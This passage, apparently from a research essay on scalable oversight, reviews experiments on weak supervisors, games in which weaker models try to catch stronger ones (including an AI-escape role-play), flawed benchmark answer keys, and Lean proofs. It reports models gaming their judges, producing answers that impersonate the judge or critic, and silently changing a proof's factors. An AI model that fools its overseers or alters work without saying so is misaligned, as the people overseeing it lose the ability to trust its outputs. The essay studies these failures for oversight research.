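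Jeon and colleagues improved on this by using several supervisors. The strong model first trained only on examples where the supervisors agreed, and then learned how much weight to give each supervisor. On three other sets of images, from new locations, hospitals or periods, average PGR rose from about 2% to 16%. The strong model usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, although it never saw the true labels.

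The supervisors in the main tests differed only in their random starting points. Human raters differ in more ways, but they may still share a false belief. If they all agreed on a wrong answer, this method would train the strong model on that answer first.

The shift did less damage on preferences. Plain training recovered 22% of the gap when supervisors who had learned to compare answers for helpfulness judged them for harmlessness instead, and 23% when the supervisors had learned to judge harmlessness. But the strong models in the first case had three times as many training examples, which may have hidden some of the damage. The experiment measured success by how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers, so a persuasive wrong answer could have counted as a success.

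Some of the PGR figures in these experiments are unstable because the supervisor's accuracy was so close to the ceiling. On one set of Amazon reviews, the supervisor scored 69.7% and the ceiling was 71.3%, so a method that lowered accuracy by 3.5 points had a PGR of about −2.2.

### Weak models as critics

A weak model may be more useful for criticizing an answer than for judging whether the answer is right. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, a weaker model criticize the answer, and the strong model revise it. On 60 problems from a mathematics competition, the weak model alone solved 40% and the strong model 72%. With the weak model's criticism, the strong model solved 75%, only two more problems than it solved alone.

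The gain was larger on a test of following instructions, where the score rose from 62% to 72%. But much of this may have come from the second attempt. When the strong model had 16 tries at each task, it succeeded at least once on 78% of tasks without criticism and 91% with it. With reused criticism, chosen where possible because it had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the figure was still 88%. The researchers did not test revision without criticism, which would have isolated the effect of a second attempt.

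On difficult science questions, the quality of the criticism mattered more. In 16 tries, the strong model found the right answer at least once on 84% of questions without criticism, 90% with ordinary criticism and 83% with harmful criticism. Someone would still have to recognize the right answer among the 16.

Jin and colleagues also train the strong model on useful criticism, so that it can improve without a critic. They keep a criticism only if it is relevant and the revised answer is correct. This step needs a reliable check of correctness, so the method as described does not yet solve the problem of supervising work that nobody can check.

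### How oversight changes with ability

PGR measures what a strong model learns from a weak one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) instead measured whether a weaker model could catch a stronger one that was trying to defeat it. They had 14 models play both roles in four games. In debate, the overseer judged which of two debaters was defending the right answer. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers tried to identify one hidden opponent. In the third game, the overseer tried to spot a flaw that another model had hidden in a program. In the fourth, a role-playing game, a monitor tried to stop an AI from escaping.

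Each model received separate Elo ratings for how well it oversaw others and how well it evaded oversight. An overseer's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((evader's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

An overseer succeeds 50% of the time when its rating equals its opponent's, and 36% of the time when its rating is 100 points lower. The researchers then related these ratings to each model's general ability. They expected ratings to stay flat while a model is too weak to play the game at all, then rise in a straight line, then flatten again once more ability brings no advantage. Results from a simple counting game showed all three stages. For the other games, they used a simpler curve where it fitted the data well enough.

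| Game | As general ability rises | Estimated success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Hidden flaws in code | Both sides improve, evaders faster | 10.0% |
| Escape role-play | Monitors improve, evaders hardly | 9.4% |

The percentages are calculated from the fitted curves. They assume a chain of overseers in which each approved model oversees a stronger one, with the number of steps chosen to give the best chance of success. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with an 80% chance each give a 64% chance overall. The models' general ratings spanned 274 points, so a gap of 400 is larger than any the researchers tested. A debate judge who guessed would be right half the time, so 51.7% is almost worthless as oversight.

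The slopes of the curves are more useful for forecasting how fast approval and correctness will diverge. Suppose overseers and evaders both gain 100 points of general ability per generation, which adds 100 points to the overseers' rating in a game and 150 to the evaders'. An overseer that starts with an even chance would succeed 43% of the time after one generation and 36% after two. If the overseers' rating rose faster than the evaders', the same progress would make oversight more reliable. The direction of the trend could therefore differ between tasks, as it did between these games.

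In the code game, more capable models won more often because more of their hidden flaws worked. When a flaw worked, the overseer was no more likely to miss it if a more capable model had written it. This is some evidence against the idea that errors automatically become harder to spot as models improve, although the flaws were simple and often obvious to people.

Engels and colleagues measured general ability by users' votes on Chatbot Arena, which they acknowledge may partly reflect how well a model pleases people. If approval has already risen faster than correctness, a 400-point gap in these ratings may correspond to a smaller gap in actual ability.

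### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A language model can probably predict human errors more easily than a small model's errors, because it learns from an enormous amount of human writing, including people's misconceptions and the kinds of argument they find convincing. Nothing comparable prepares it to imitate a small model. A forecast based on these experiments is therefore likely to be too optimistic. Larger models copied fewer errors in the experiments, but they could even copy more when the raters are human, since they are better at predicting what people write. Burns and colleagues suggested checking this by having third-graders supervise a strong model.

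In most of these experiments, the strong model learns from a fixed set of labels, which its own answers cannot affect. In RLHF, the model produces new answers and training favours those that score highest. Burns and colleagues tested how well their reward models predicted preferences but did not optimize a language model against them. Suppose one answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model and gets the highest score. The flaw would hardly affect a test on ordinary answers, but a system that picked the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers would choose one that exploits it about 63% of the time. Gao and colleagues measured the decline in quality that this kind of search can cause. A forecast based on fixed labels will therefore tend to be too optimistic as well.

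The strong models' original training text may also have included the answers, or similar questions. The weak labels then only had to draw out knowledge that people had already written down. Questions that no person can solve will have no written answers, so this too makes the results look better than they should. But it is unlikely to explain all of the recovery, because Burns and colleagues also found some in image models that had learned from pictures without any labels. One of these models, trained on labels from a weak supervisor that was right 57% of the time, reached 64% against a ceiling of 75%, for a PGR of about 42%.

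Some other differences make the experiments too pessimistic. A weak model has to solve a question to label it, whereas a person can read the strong model's answer, test it, look up its sources and ask another AI for help. If checking is easier than solving, people should supervise better than we would expect from their own answers. The widest gaps between weak and strong models in these experiments may also be larger than the first gaps people will face. Burns and colleagues consider a plan in which people need to handle a difference in effective computing power of at most about 10,000 times, but their largest model had ten million times as much as their smallest. The evaders in the oversight games were also told to defeat their overseers, unlike most models answering ordinary questions.

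## How to know what is correct when raters cannot tell

Most of the experiments described so far treated experts' answers or programmers' tests as correct. Once a model is about as good as those experts, a difference between its answer and theirs may be due to the experts' mistake, and asking another expert may not settle which answer is right.

### Errors in expert answer keys

Audits in 2026 found large numbers of errors in several leading benchmarks. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days to solve. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem before its release. Epoch AI, the research organization that runs the benchmark, said that second reviews of a random sample suggested about 1 in 20 problems needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third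 of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 as corrected and 12 as removed. Some corrections may not have changed an answer, but expert reviewers had missed most of these errors, and they were probably better qualified than most raters.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks based on real bug reports. A model has to fix each bug without seeing the tests used to check the fix. OpenAI selected the tasks in 2024 by having three engineers independently check each of 1,699 candidates. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a second review, covering 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers re-examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of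 the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, so a working fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

Those roughly 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, and the best model at the time failed only 19% of it. Much of what the benchmark counted as error may therefore have been correct work. However, models passed some of the flawed tasks, so the flawed tasks and the failed ones do not fully overlap. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned an option that it knew from the software's release notes and that the tests required but the task did not.

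OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher put the figure at 27.4%, and a separate group of engineers put it at 34.1%. An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

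The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the models must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 10% of the total. Some of those passes are probably incomplete fixes, since the engineers judged that the main problem with 9.4% of the tasks was that their tests check too little.

### How a faulty key distorts the miss rate

Suppose an answer key marks 100 of a model's outputs wrong, but 30 of them are in fact right. Raters approve 28 of the 70 real errors and 27 of the 30 right answers. Their true miss rate is 40%, but the key counts all 55 approvals as mistakes and gives 55%. If f is the share of outputs marked wrong that are really right, then

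measured miss rate = (1 − f)·m + f·h

where m is the true miss rate and h is the share of correct outputs that raters approve.

The distortion grows as models improve, because the models make fewer real errors while the answer key's mistakes remain. In the invented example below, three successive models answer the same questions, and the raters are equally good at judging all of them.

| Invented example | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
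|---|---|---|---|
| Marked wrong and really wrong | 70 | 35 | 10 |
| Marked wrong but in fact right | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Real errors approved | 28 | 14 | 4 |
| Right answers approved | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| True miss rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Measured miss rate | 55% | 63% | 78% |

Anyone who trusted the answer key would conclude that the models' errors were becoming much more convincing. Pessimists predict this trend, so such a finding should count as evidence for them only after someone has checked the key.

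Answer keys can also hide a real gap between approval and correctness. If the experts who wrote the key share a false belief with the raters, a model that repeats the belief is marked right and approved, so its error doesn't add to the measured gap. Nor does the gap grow when a model gives the true answer and is marked wrong and rejected. Yet pessimists expect models to learn these shared false beliefs.

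Rechecking only the answers that the key marks wrong can change marks from wrong to right, but it misses the wrong answers that the key accepted. The audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that a model often failed, so it was bound to find mainly tests that were too strict. Rechecking a random sample of accepted answers as well would give a fairer estimate of the key's errors, provided the people doing it are more reliable than the key.

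### Machine-checked proofs

A proof checker can verify a proof without relying on a more reliable person. Lean, the best-known one, is a programming language that checks whether every step of a proof follows from earlier steps or accepted axioms. If the theorem is stated correctly in Lean and the proof passes, the theorem is almost certainly true, even if few people can follow the argument. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that Lean surely has bugs, but that they will probably cause very few false results.

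A wrong statement is the more likely problem. In 2022, a reader of the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* noticed that one theorem in an OpenAI release had an f where it should have had a g, which made the problem much easier. The proof was valid, but it proved a different theorem from the intended one.

OpenAI's October 2026 release of AI-written math manuscripts shows what such checks can cover. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts that it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Within a day, OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others, one because it contained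 a sign error and two because they depended on it. Infobae reports that outside experts found the error, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that an internal audit found it.

We can't reliably estimate an error rate from these withdrawals and revisions, because nobody has checked most of the other manuscripts as closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of them to be correct or fixable but some to contain serious errors. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his field, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had been verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

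Researchers could use a release like this to measure how well people judge work beyond their own ability. They would show mathematicians the written proofs, record their verdicts, and then compare the verdicts with the Lean results. For results without a Lean proof, they could collect verdicts now, before anyone knows whether the proofs are correct, and check them against the further formalizations OpenAI has promised.

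However, a Lean proof establishes that the theorem is true, not that the written argument for it is valid. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but the proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the right value is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without flagging the change, and returned a valid proof. A researcher who took the Lean result as the standard would have marked a mathematician wrong for correctly rejecting the original argument.

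The same mismatch occurs in a much more important case. OpenAI announced in September that its model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Bastounis and colleagues found that one estimate in the written proof requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest version in the Lean code requires five and so proves something weaker. Another estimate has a different form and proof in the Lean code. They do not claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

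Raters should therefore judge whether the theorem is true, which Lean can settle. If they are judging the argument, someone also has to check that the Lean version follows it step by step. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no general procedure can guarantee a faithful translation of mathematical prose, but careful people may still manage one for a particular paper, because the result is about all possible texts.

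Lean is also much better at identifying right outputs than wrong ones, which are needed to measure the miss rate. A missing Lean proof may only mean that nobody has finished writing it. An OpenAI model settled a question that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed about distances between points with an 18-page proof. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite. In Epoch AI's test on 68 unsolved Erdős problems, GPT-6 Astra produced a verified answer to two. Its other attempts ran out of budget, so they did not show whether those conjectures were true or false.

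Certifying an error requires evidence such as a Lean proof that the claimed theorem is false. GPT-6 Astra disproved one Erdős conjecture with a counterexample, but such disproofs will be rarer than confirmed theorems, and the claims involved may be unusually easy to refute. Formalized results may also be simpler than the rest, so even if raters missed few of the errors among them, that would not show that raters could judge the others.

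Formal checks can keep up with a small set of results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, included a Lean proof for every result. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop the Navier-Stokes proof and 17 hours to formalize and verify it. If formalization keeps getting easier for models, the share of mathematics that can be checked independently of raters should grow, even as the proofs become harder for people to read.

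Without such a check, people still have to verify the answers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents a model's attempts at ten research problems, acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. In October, OpenAI claimed to have a 1,147-page proof that Yang-Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, is mathematically sound. It has kept the proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it.

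Experts may also reject correct work. A senior mathematician found one of the October manuscripts so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin", according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). If many of the unreadable manuscripts turn out to be correct, raters will have approved fewer manuscripts than were correct, in one of the few fields where they are clearly judging work they could not have produced.

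Like the hard-to-check work in the forecasts, these proofs take even specialists a long time to judge. But a conclusion such as "this honesty test will still work on the next model" lacks the precise statement that a theorem has. Lean also can't check whether a result is interesting, and Greenblatt and Leike expect that kind of judgement to stay difficult.

### Forecasts of events

Forecasts cover less tidy subjects, such as elections, prices or the outcome of a drug trial, and raters must judge them before anyone knows the truth. Researchers could show raters two forecasts with the models' reasons, ask which is better, and later score both against what happened. This would show whether people prefer a well-argued forecast to an accurate one.

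A single event is weak evidence of how good a forecast was. If a model gives a 70% chance and the event does not happen, the forecast may still have been the best possible one. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the true chance is 70%, and two models forecast 70% and 60%. The better forecast scores 0.09 against 0.16 if the event happens, but 0.49 against 0.36 if it does not, so the worse forecast scores better 30% of the time. The better forecast's average lead is only 0.01, and it takes about 340 unrelated events of this kind for that lead to reach twice its standard error.

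Forecasting is closer than proof is to research judgement because it requires weighing incomplete evidence. But the score covers only the final probability, so a model could reach a good forecast through bad reasoning. Researchers also need questions that resolve within months. Predictions about what an untested AI system would do with more power may resolve too late to be useful, and researchers cannot repeat them hundreds of times.

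### Games with strong engines

Chess programs play far better than any person, so they can score moves that even grandmasters misjudge. Researchers could have a model recommend a move and explain it, ask players whether the move is good, and then reveal the engine's evaluation. They could quickly test many capability gaps by recruiting raters from beginners to grandmasters and varying the strength of the program that chooses the moves. For endgames with seven or fewer pieces, complete databases give the true result of every position, so researchers would not have to rely on an engine's evaluation.

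The method needs a chess engine much stronger than the model being scored. It scores only the move, so a good move with a false explanation would count as correct. Chess is also a poor match for hard-to-check work, because everyone agrees on what winning means and the whole situation is visible on the board. The method would help show whether raters' judgement fails gradually or suddenly as the model surpasses them, but the rate of failure might be very different in research.

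### Deliberately planted errors

Researchers can plant an error in a piece of work and ask reviewers to find it, so that they know the correct answer in advance. Unlike proofs and games, planted errors can be used with almost any material, including the collections of alignment research that Bowkis and colleagues proposed to test. Researchers can also show some reviewers the document with the error and others the same document without it, which keeps everything else in the document constant.

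Planting errors in a document can help researchers estimate how many natural errors reviewers have missed. Suppose researchers plant 20 errors, and reviewers find 12 of them along with 9 natural ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the reviewers have caught about 60% of the natural errors too. That means the document started with about 15 natural errors, and about 6 remain.

That assumption is doubtful for a model trained on approval, because the training removes the errors that raters notice. If reviewers catch natural errors only half as often as planted ones, the 9 they found imply about 30 in total, with 21 still hidden. Researchers could plant more realistic errors by having a model write many flawed versions and keeping those that a separate group of raters most often approves.

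The original work may also contain mistakes that no one knows about. A reviewer who finds one is right to report it, but a simple scoring rule would count the report as a false alarm. FrontierMath has the same problem, and it will be worst in fields where experts can't certify that the original work was sound.

### Mutually consistent answers

People can find some of a model's errors without knowing the correct answers, by checking whether its answers contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied this idea to a chess engine, language models that forecast events, and AI systems that made bail decisions. The engine sometimes gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get worse over time, which is impossible. In one case, a system granted a defendant bail only after the researchers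 added a serious crime to the defendant's criminal record.

A model's contradictions set a minimum for the gap between approval and correctness. Suppose a model answers each of 500 yes-or-no questions twice, in different wording, and contradicts itself on 80. At least one answer in each contradictory pair is wrong, so at most 920 of the 1,000 answers (92%) are correct. If raters who see the answers one at a time approve 95% of them, the gap is at least 3 points. If they approved both answers in a contradictory pair, they approved at least one wrong answer.

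The true gap could be much larger, because a model can be consistently wrong. A misconception it learned from its raters would probably appear in its answers to both versions of the question. Training a model to be consistent could also remove the contradictions without correcting the underlying errors, so the test would detect fewer of them.

Raters can give their verdicts before anyone compares the answers. The method also applies to questions that nobody can settle, which makes it one of the few standards available for the hard-to-check work in the forecasts. But someone has to decide which answers are incompatible. That is easy for a yes-or-no question and its negation, but harder for two pieces of advice about a research plan, where a small change in the plan's description could be a good reason to change the advice.

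## How a trend could be projected, and what experiment would decide

With a trustworthy standard of truth, researchers could measure approval and correctness for several models and extend the trend to a model that nobody has built. Wrong outputs that raters approve make up (1 − c)·m of all outputs, where c is the share of outputs that are correct and m is the miss rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters approve. Researchers would have to project c and m separately and then combine them, because the gap between approval and correctness depends on quantities that can move in opposite directions, and a single line through the measured gaps would not capture this.

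### Three curves through the same data

In an invented example, researchers test three models that are 0, 1 and 2 points above their raters on some agreed capability scale. Raters judge 100 wrong outputs from each model and approve 30, 40 and 50 of them, respectively. The researchers want to know the miss rate, meaning the share of wrong outputs that raters approve, for a model 6 points above its raters.

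A common choice is a logistic curve, in which the log-odds of a miss rise in a straight line with the capability gap g:

log(m/(1 − m)) = −0.84 + 0.424·g

This curve fits all three points and gives a miss rate of about 0.85 at a gap of 6. But the miss rate might level off at 0.60, perhaps because some kinds of error never get past a careful reader:

m = 0.60 − 0.30·e^(−0.4·g)

This curve gives about 0.57 at a gap of 6. At a gap of 2 it gives 0.47 instead of the observed 0.50, but the standard error there is 5 points, so the data can't rule out the curve. The miss rate could also follow the levelling curve until a gap of 4 and then jump to 0.90, and the data would not show this threshold.

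| Capability gap | Observed miss rate | Logistic curve | Levelling curve | Levelling curve with a jump at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 3 | not measured | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 6 | not measured | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.90 |

Gao and colleagues found a real threshold when they varied the amount of training data. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and all sizes improved with more data above that number. Experiments that stopped at 2,000 comparisons would have suggested that more data doesn't help.

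Testing a more capable model would distinguish the logistic curve from the levelling one with fewer judgements than further testing of the same three models. If we treat both curves as fixed, telling them apart would take about 1,500 wrong outputs at a gap of 2, but about 200 at a gap of 3. Neither test would rule out a jump at a larger gap.

Engels and colleagues fit their oversight games with either a straight line or one that flattens, and chose between them using a statistical criterion that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. But when they projected to a 400-point gap, they assumed that ratings never flatten.

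In the invented example, the forecast depends even more on how often the model is right than on the choice of curve. If the model at a gap of 6 is right 95% of the time, approved errors make up about 3% of its outputs under the levelling curve and 4% under the logistic one. If people give it harder tasks and it is right only 70% of the time, the figures are 17% and 25%. Assuming the wrong one of these two levels of correctness therefore changes the forecast about sixfold, while using the wrong curve changes it by about half.

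To project the gap, the forecaster also needs to know what share of correct answers raters reject. If they reject 5%, the gap under both curves is slightly negative when 95% of answers are correct, and 14 to 22 points when 70% are.

Correctness can also affect the miss rate directly. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, raises the concern that human auditors who see almost nothing but acceptable work will struggle to stay attentive enough to catch rare failures. If so, a model that makes fewer errors may have a higher miss rate even if its errors are no more convincing.

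### Why measurements become more expensive

Only wrong outputs give information about the miss rate, and better models produce fewer of them. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 0.40 and 0.50, using the usual 5% significance level. The number of wrong outputs they need from each model is roughly

n = 7.85·[0.40·0.60 + 0.50·0.50]/(0.10)²

or about 390 after a small refinement. If half of a model's outputs are wrong, raters have to judge about 780 to cover that many errors. If 5% are wrong, they have to judge some 7,700, and if 1% are wrong, about 39,000.

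Wen and colleagues allowed ten minutes per program. At that rate, judging 7,700 programs would take almost 1,300 hours for each model, whereas their whole study took 150 hours. Gao and colleagues say they used a model as the gold standard because human labels are expensive. They note that small effects require many labels to detect and that fitting a curve requires many separate measurements.

Researchers can avoid most of this rating work by checking the outputs for correctness first and showing raters a sample that is half wrong. Raters would then judge only 780 outputs, although all 7,700 would still need checking. However, raters are likely to search harder for errors when half the outputs are wrong than when one in twenty is. Some raters should therefore see the natural mix, so that researchers can estimate how much the half-wrong sample changes raters' behaviour.

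### Choosing the horizontal axis

Plotting a curve also requires a measure of how far a model surpasses its raters. Parameter counts are easy to obtain and work reasonably well within one family of models, but they work badly across families and can't be used to compare a model with human raters.

An index that combines many benchmarks can compare models from different developers, but its average may hide a model's weakness on the task raters are judging. Elo ratings based on users' votes are a problem because approval then influences both the horizontal axis and the outcome.

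A better measure would compare how well models and unaided raters answer the same questions. If a model is right 90% of the time and its raters 60%, the difference in log-odds is log(0.9/0.1) − log(0.6/0.4), or about 1.8. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the difference from the same raters is about 2.5. This scale still separates models with near-perfect scores, though small errors in the answer key matter more there. The raters' score should come from answering questions rather than judging answers, because their skill at judging is close to what the curve is meant to predict.

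Even with a good axis, released models would not form a clean series, because training methods, raters and tasks change together between releases. Suppose the miss rate would rise from 0.30 to 0.40 to 0.50 over three releases if nothing else changed, but the developer hires better raters for the third release, which lowers that release's miss rate by 12 points. The observed series is then 0.30, 0.40, 0.38. A forecaster might conclude that the trend had reversed, when the drop came from a single improvement that the developer may not be able to repeat.

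A forecast in years also requires an assumption about how fast the capability gap grows. In the invented example, the gap would take four years to grow from 2 to 6 if models gain one unit a year, and eight years if they gain half a unit a year.

### A study that varied both model and judge

The closest existing experiment, reported in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), used language models as judges to test whether the capability gap or the judge's quality determines how quickly a model learns to fool the judge. Wang trained models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school math problems, rewarding them when a judge considered their answers correct. The judges saw each problem and solution but not the true answer, which Wang used only for scoring. He fixed the main comparisons before running the relevant experiments. Average accuracy rose by no more than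 4 points in any of the 12 pairings of model and judge, but the judge accepted more answers in every pairing where he recorded this.

Subtracting accuracy from the judge's acceptance rate on the same 200 test problems gives the approval-correctness gap before and after 150 steps of training:

| Judge | Gap for the 0.5-billion model (points) | Gap for the 1.5-billion model (points) |
|---|---|---|
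| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 35 → 91 | 17 → 56 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 27 → 80 | 4 → 49 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 24 → 66 | 8 → 31 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 14 → 25 | 5 → 17 |

The gap grew more for the smaller model with each of the three smaller judges, and by about the same amount for both models with the largest judge. The judge's quality made a much bigger difference than the model's size. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' result for reward models, although both experiments tested only two sizes of language model.

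The miss rates before training are less reassuring, because every judge in the table accepted a larger share of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's wrong answers than of the 0.5-billion-parameter model's, by 6 to 11 percentage points. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of right answers, so general leniency doesn't explain the difference. The larger model's errors may have been more convincing, or it may have solved the easier problems, so that its remaining errors were on harder ones.

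Wang tested whether the capability gap between judge and model determines how soon the model fools the judge. If it does, a model should take longer to fool a judge with a larger lead. But the 0.5-billion-parameter model fooled the 3-billion Qwen judge 3.5 times sooner than the 1.5-billion model fooled the 7-billion one, even though the 3-billion judge had the larger lead. A second comparison also went against this prediction. However, with only 12 pairings, Wang could not statistically separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's quality.

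The effect of model size also depended on the threshold he chose for counting a judge as fooled. His main threshold was a miss rate that had risen halfway from its starting value to 100%. By that measure, the larger model fooled the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge in less than half as many steps as the smaller one. When he lowered the threshold to 30% of the way, the two models took about the same number of steps.

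Wang included one judge with fewer parameters than the model it supervised, and found no sign that its smaller size made it easier to fool. But the judge solved the problems about as well as the model did, so the experiment hardly tests what happens when models surpass their raters. Judges of similar size also differed greatly. Against judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the rise in the miss rate settled between 37% and 85% of the possible rise, depending on the judge's model family.

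Wang, the study's only author, used no human raters. He relied on an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, for all computations and for drafting the paper, and says he checked all the numbers.

### A study with and without help for the judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) came closer to testing whether help for raters can keep up with stronger models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Flash-Lite as its judge. In one arm, the judge saw only the model's solution. In the other, it also saw a critique from a second copy of the model, which was rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. As in Wang's experiment, the researchers used true answers only for scoring.

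Without the critic, the model's reward rose while its accuracy peaked and then fell. With the critic, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with the critic (74.7%) than without it (72.6%), and a model rewarded for true answers reached 77.3%. The sustained accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

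Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The model exploited the weaker judge sooner. Letting the model reply to the critic brought the model's accuracy almost back to the level it had reached with the stronger judge and no reply. The judge's verdicts then deteriorated about as fast as in that earlier setting, but from a lower starting point. The researchers suggest that the rate of deterioration may matter more than the judge's accuracy at any moment, which is a good reason to measure the miss rate several times during training.

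Help from a critic could also fail. When the researchers didn't limit the length of critiques, the critic wrote very long ones and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. They had to cap critiques at 150 words or fewer. Choosing a limit would be harder without an answer key.

Human raters would probably have rejected some of the answers that fooled the unaided judge, because about 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of the model's answers contained commentary that impersonated the judge or the critic. Kenton and colleagues varied the judge's ability and the amount of help but did not repeat the training with models of different sizes, so their results don't show how the benefit of debate changes as models improve.

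### Human trials that nobody has run

Research agendas describe most of the missing human experiment but don't specify a series of model sizes. UK AISI's agenda covers models that know more than their raters and are trained on the raters' judgements, where the raters can get help from less expert AI systems. It proposes trials of pooling raters' opinions, giving raters more time and letting them question the model. *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about AI assistance for raters, describes a crossing point beyond which people can no longer supervise what models produce. Researchers would have to measure both human judgement and model ability across several models to locate that point.

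*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known literature on extending human oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research would produce. It also finds no documented case of a leading developer using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

### An experiment that could decide

The experiment would use at least four models of one family, each several times larger than the last, with the same training data and preference-training recipe. The smallest should be about as good as the raters at the task, and the largest far better. Suitable tasks would be mathematics with machine-checked answers or programming problems with well-audited tests. Raters and reward models should have access to everything the model is given, because the critique in ICLR Blogposts showed that hidden and shortened texts undermined the earlier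 experiment.

Researchers would train one copy of each model on the judgements of unaided raters and another on the same people's judgements with AI help. For both copies, the true answers would stay hidden from the raters, the reward models and the training process. A third copy, rewarded for true answers, would show whether the training method can improve accuracy at all. Wang's version of this control raised the larger model's accuracy by about 5 points but had no clear effect on the smaller one, so he couldn't attribute the smaller model's lack of progress to the judge.

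The assistant should improve along with the models it helps to judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites an earlier finding that larger models write answers that are harder to criticize but are also better critics. An experiment with a fixed assistant would capture only the first effect. Researchers could also have raters judge a task in smaller parts. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this helps only if people judge the parts more accurately than the whole, and say it is still unclear how often this is true of alignment research.

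Raters would judge each original model with and without help, and each trained copy under the conditions in which raters had supervised it. That makes four conditions for each of four model sizes, or 16 in total, leaving out the copies rewarded for true answers. With 390 wrong outputs and 390 right ones in each condition, the experiment would need about 12,500 judgements. For reading questions, Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes per judgement and had a top rate of $3, so the judgements would take about 620 hours and cost about $37,000. Programming questions would take about 2,100 hours and cost about $112,000 at their top rate of $9. These figures exclude the trial with the natural mix of errors and the judgements needed to train the reward models.

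Each training run also needs repeating, because more raters can't reduce differences between runs. In one of Wang's pairings, a model fooled its judge after 119 steps in one run but hadn't after at least 150 steps in the other three. Three repetitions of each human-supervised run would require 24 runs. If each took three days on eight processors, as the corrected rerun in ICLR Blogposts did, they would occupy eight processors for about ten weeks. Models larger than the one in that rerun would need more processor time.

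### What each side should predict

Nobody has registered predictions for this experiment, but the arguments on each side imply different results. For each argument, the table shows how the miss rate should change as models grow and which results would count against it.

| Argument | Trained without help | Trained with help | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
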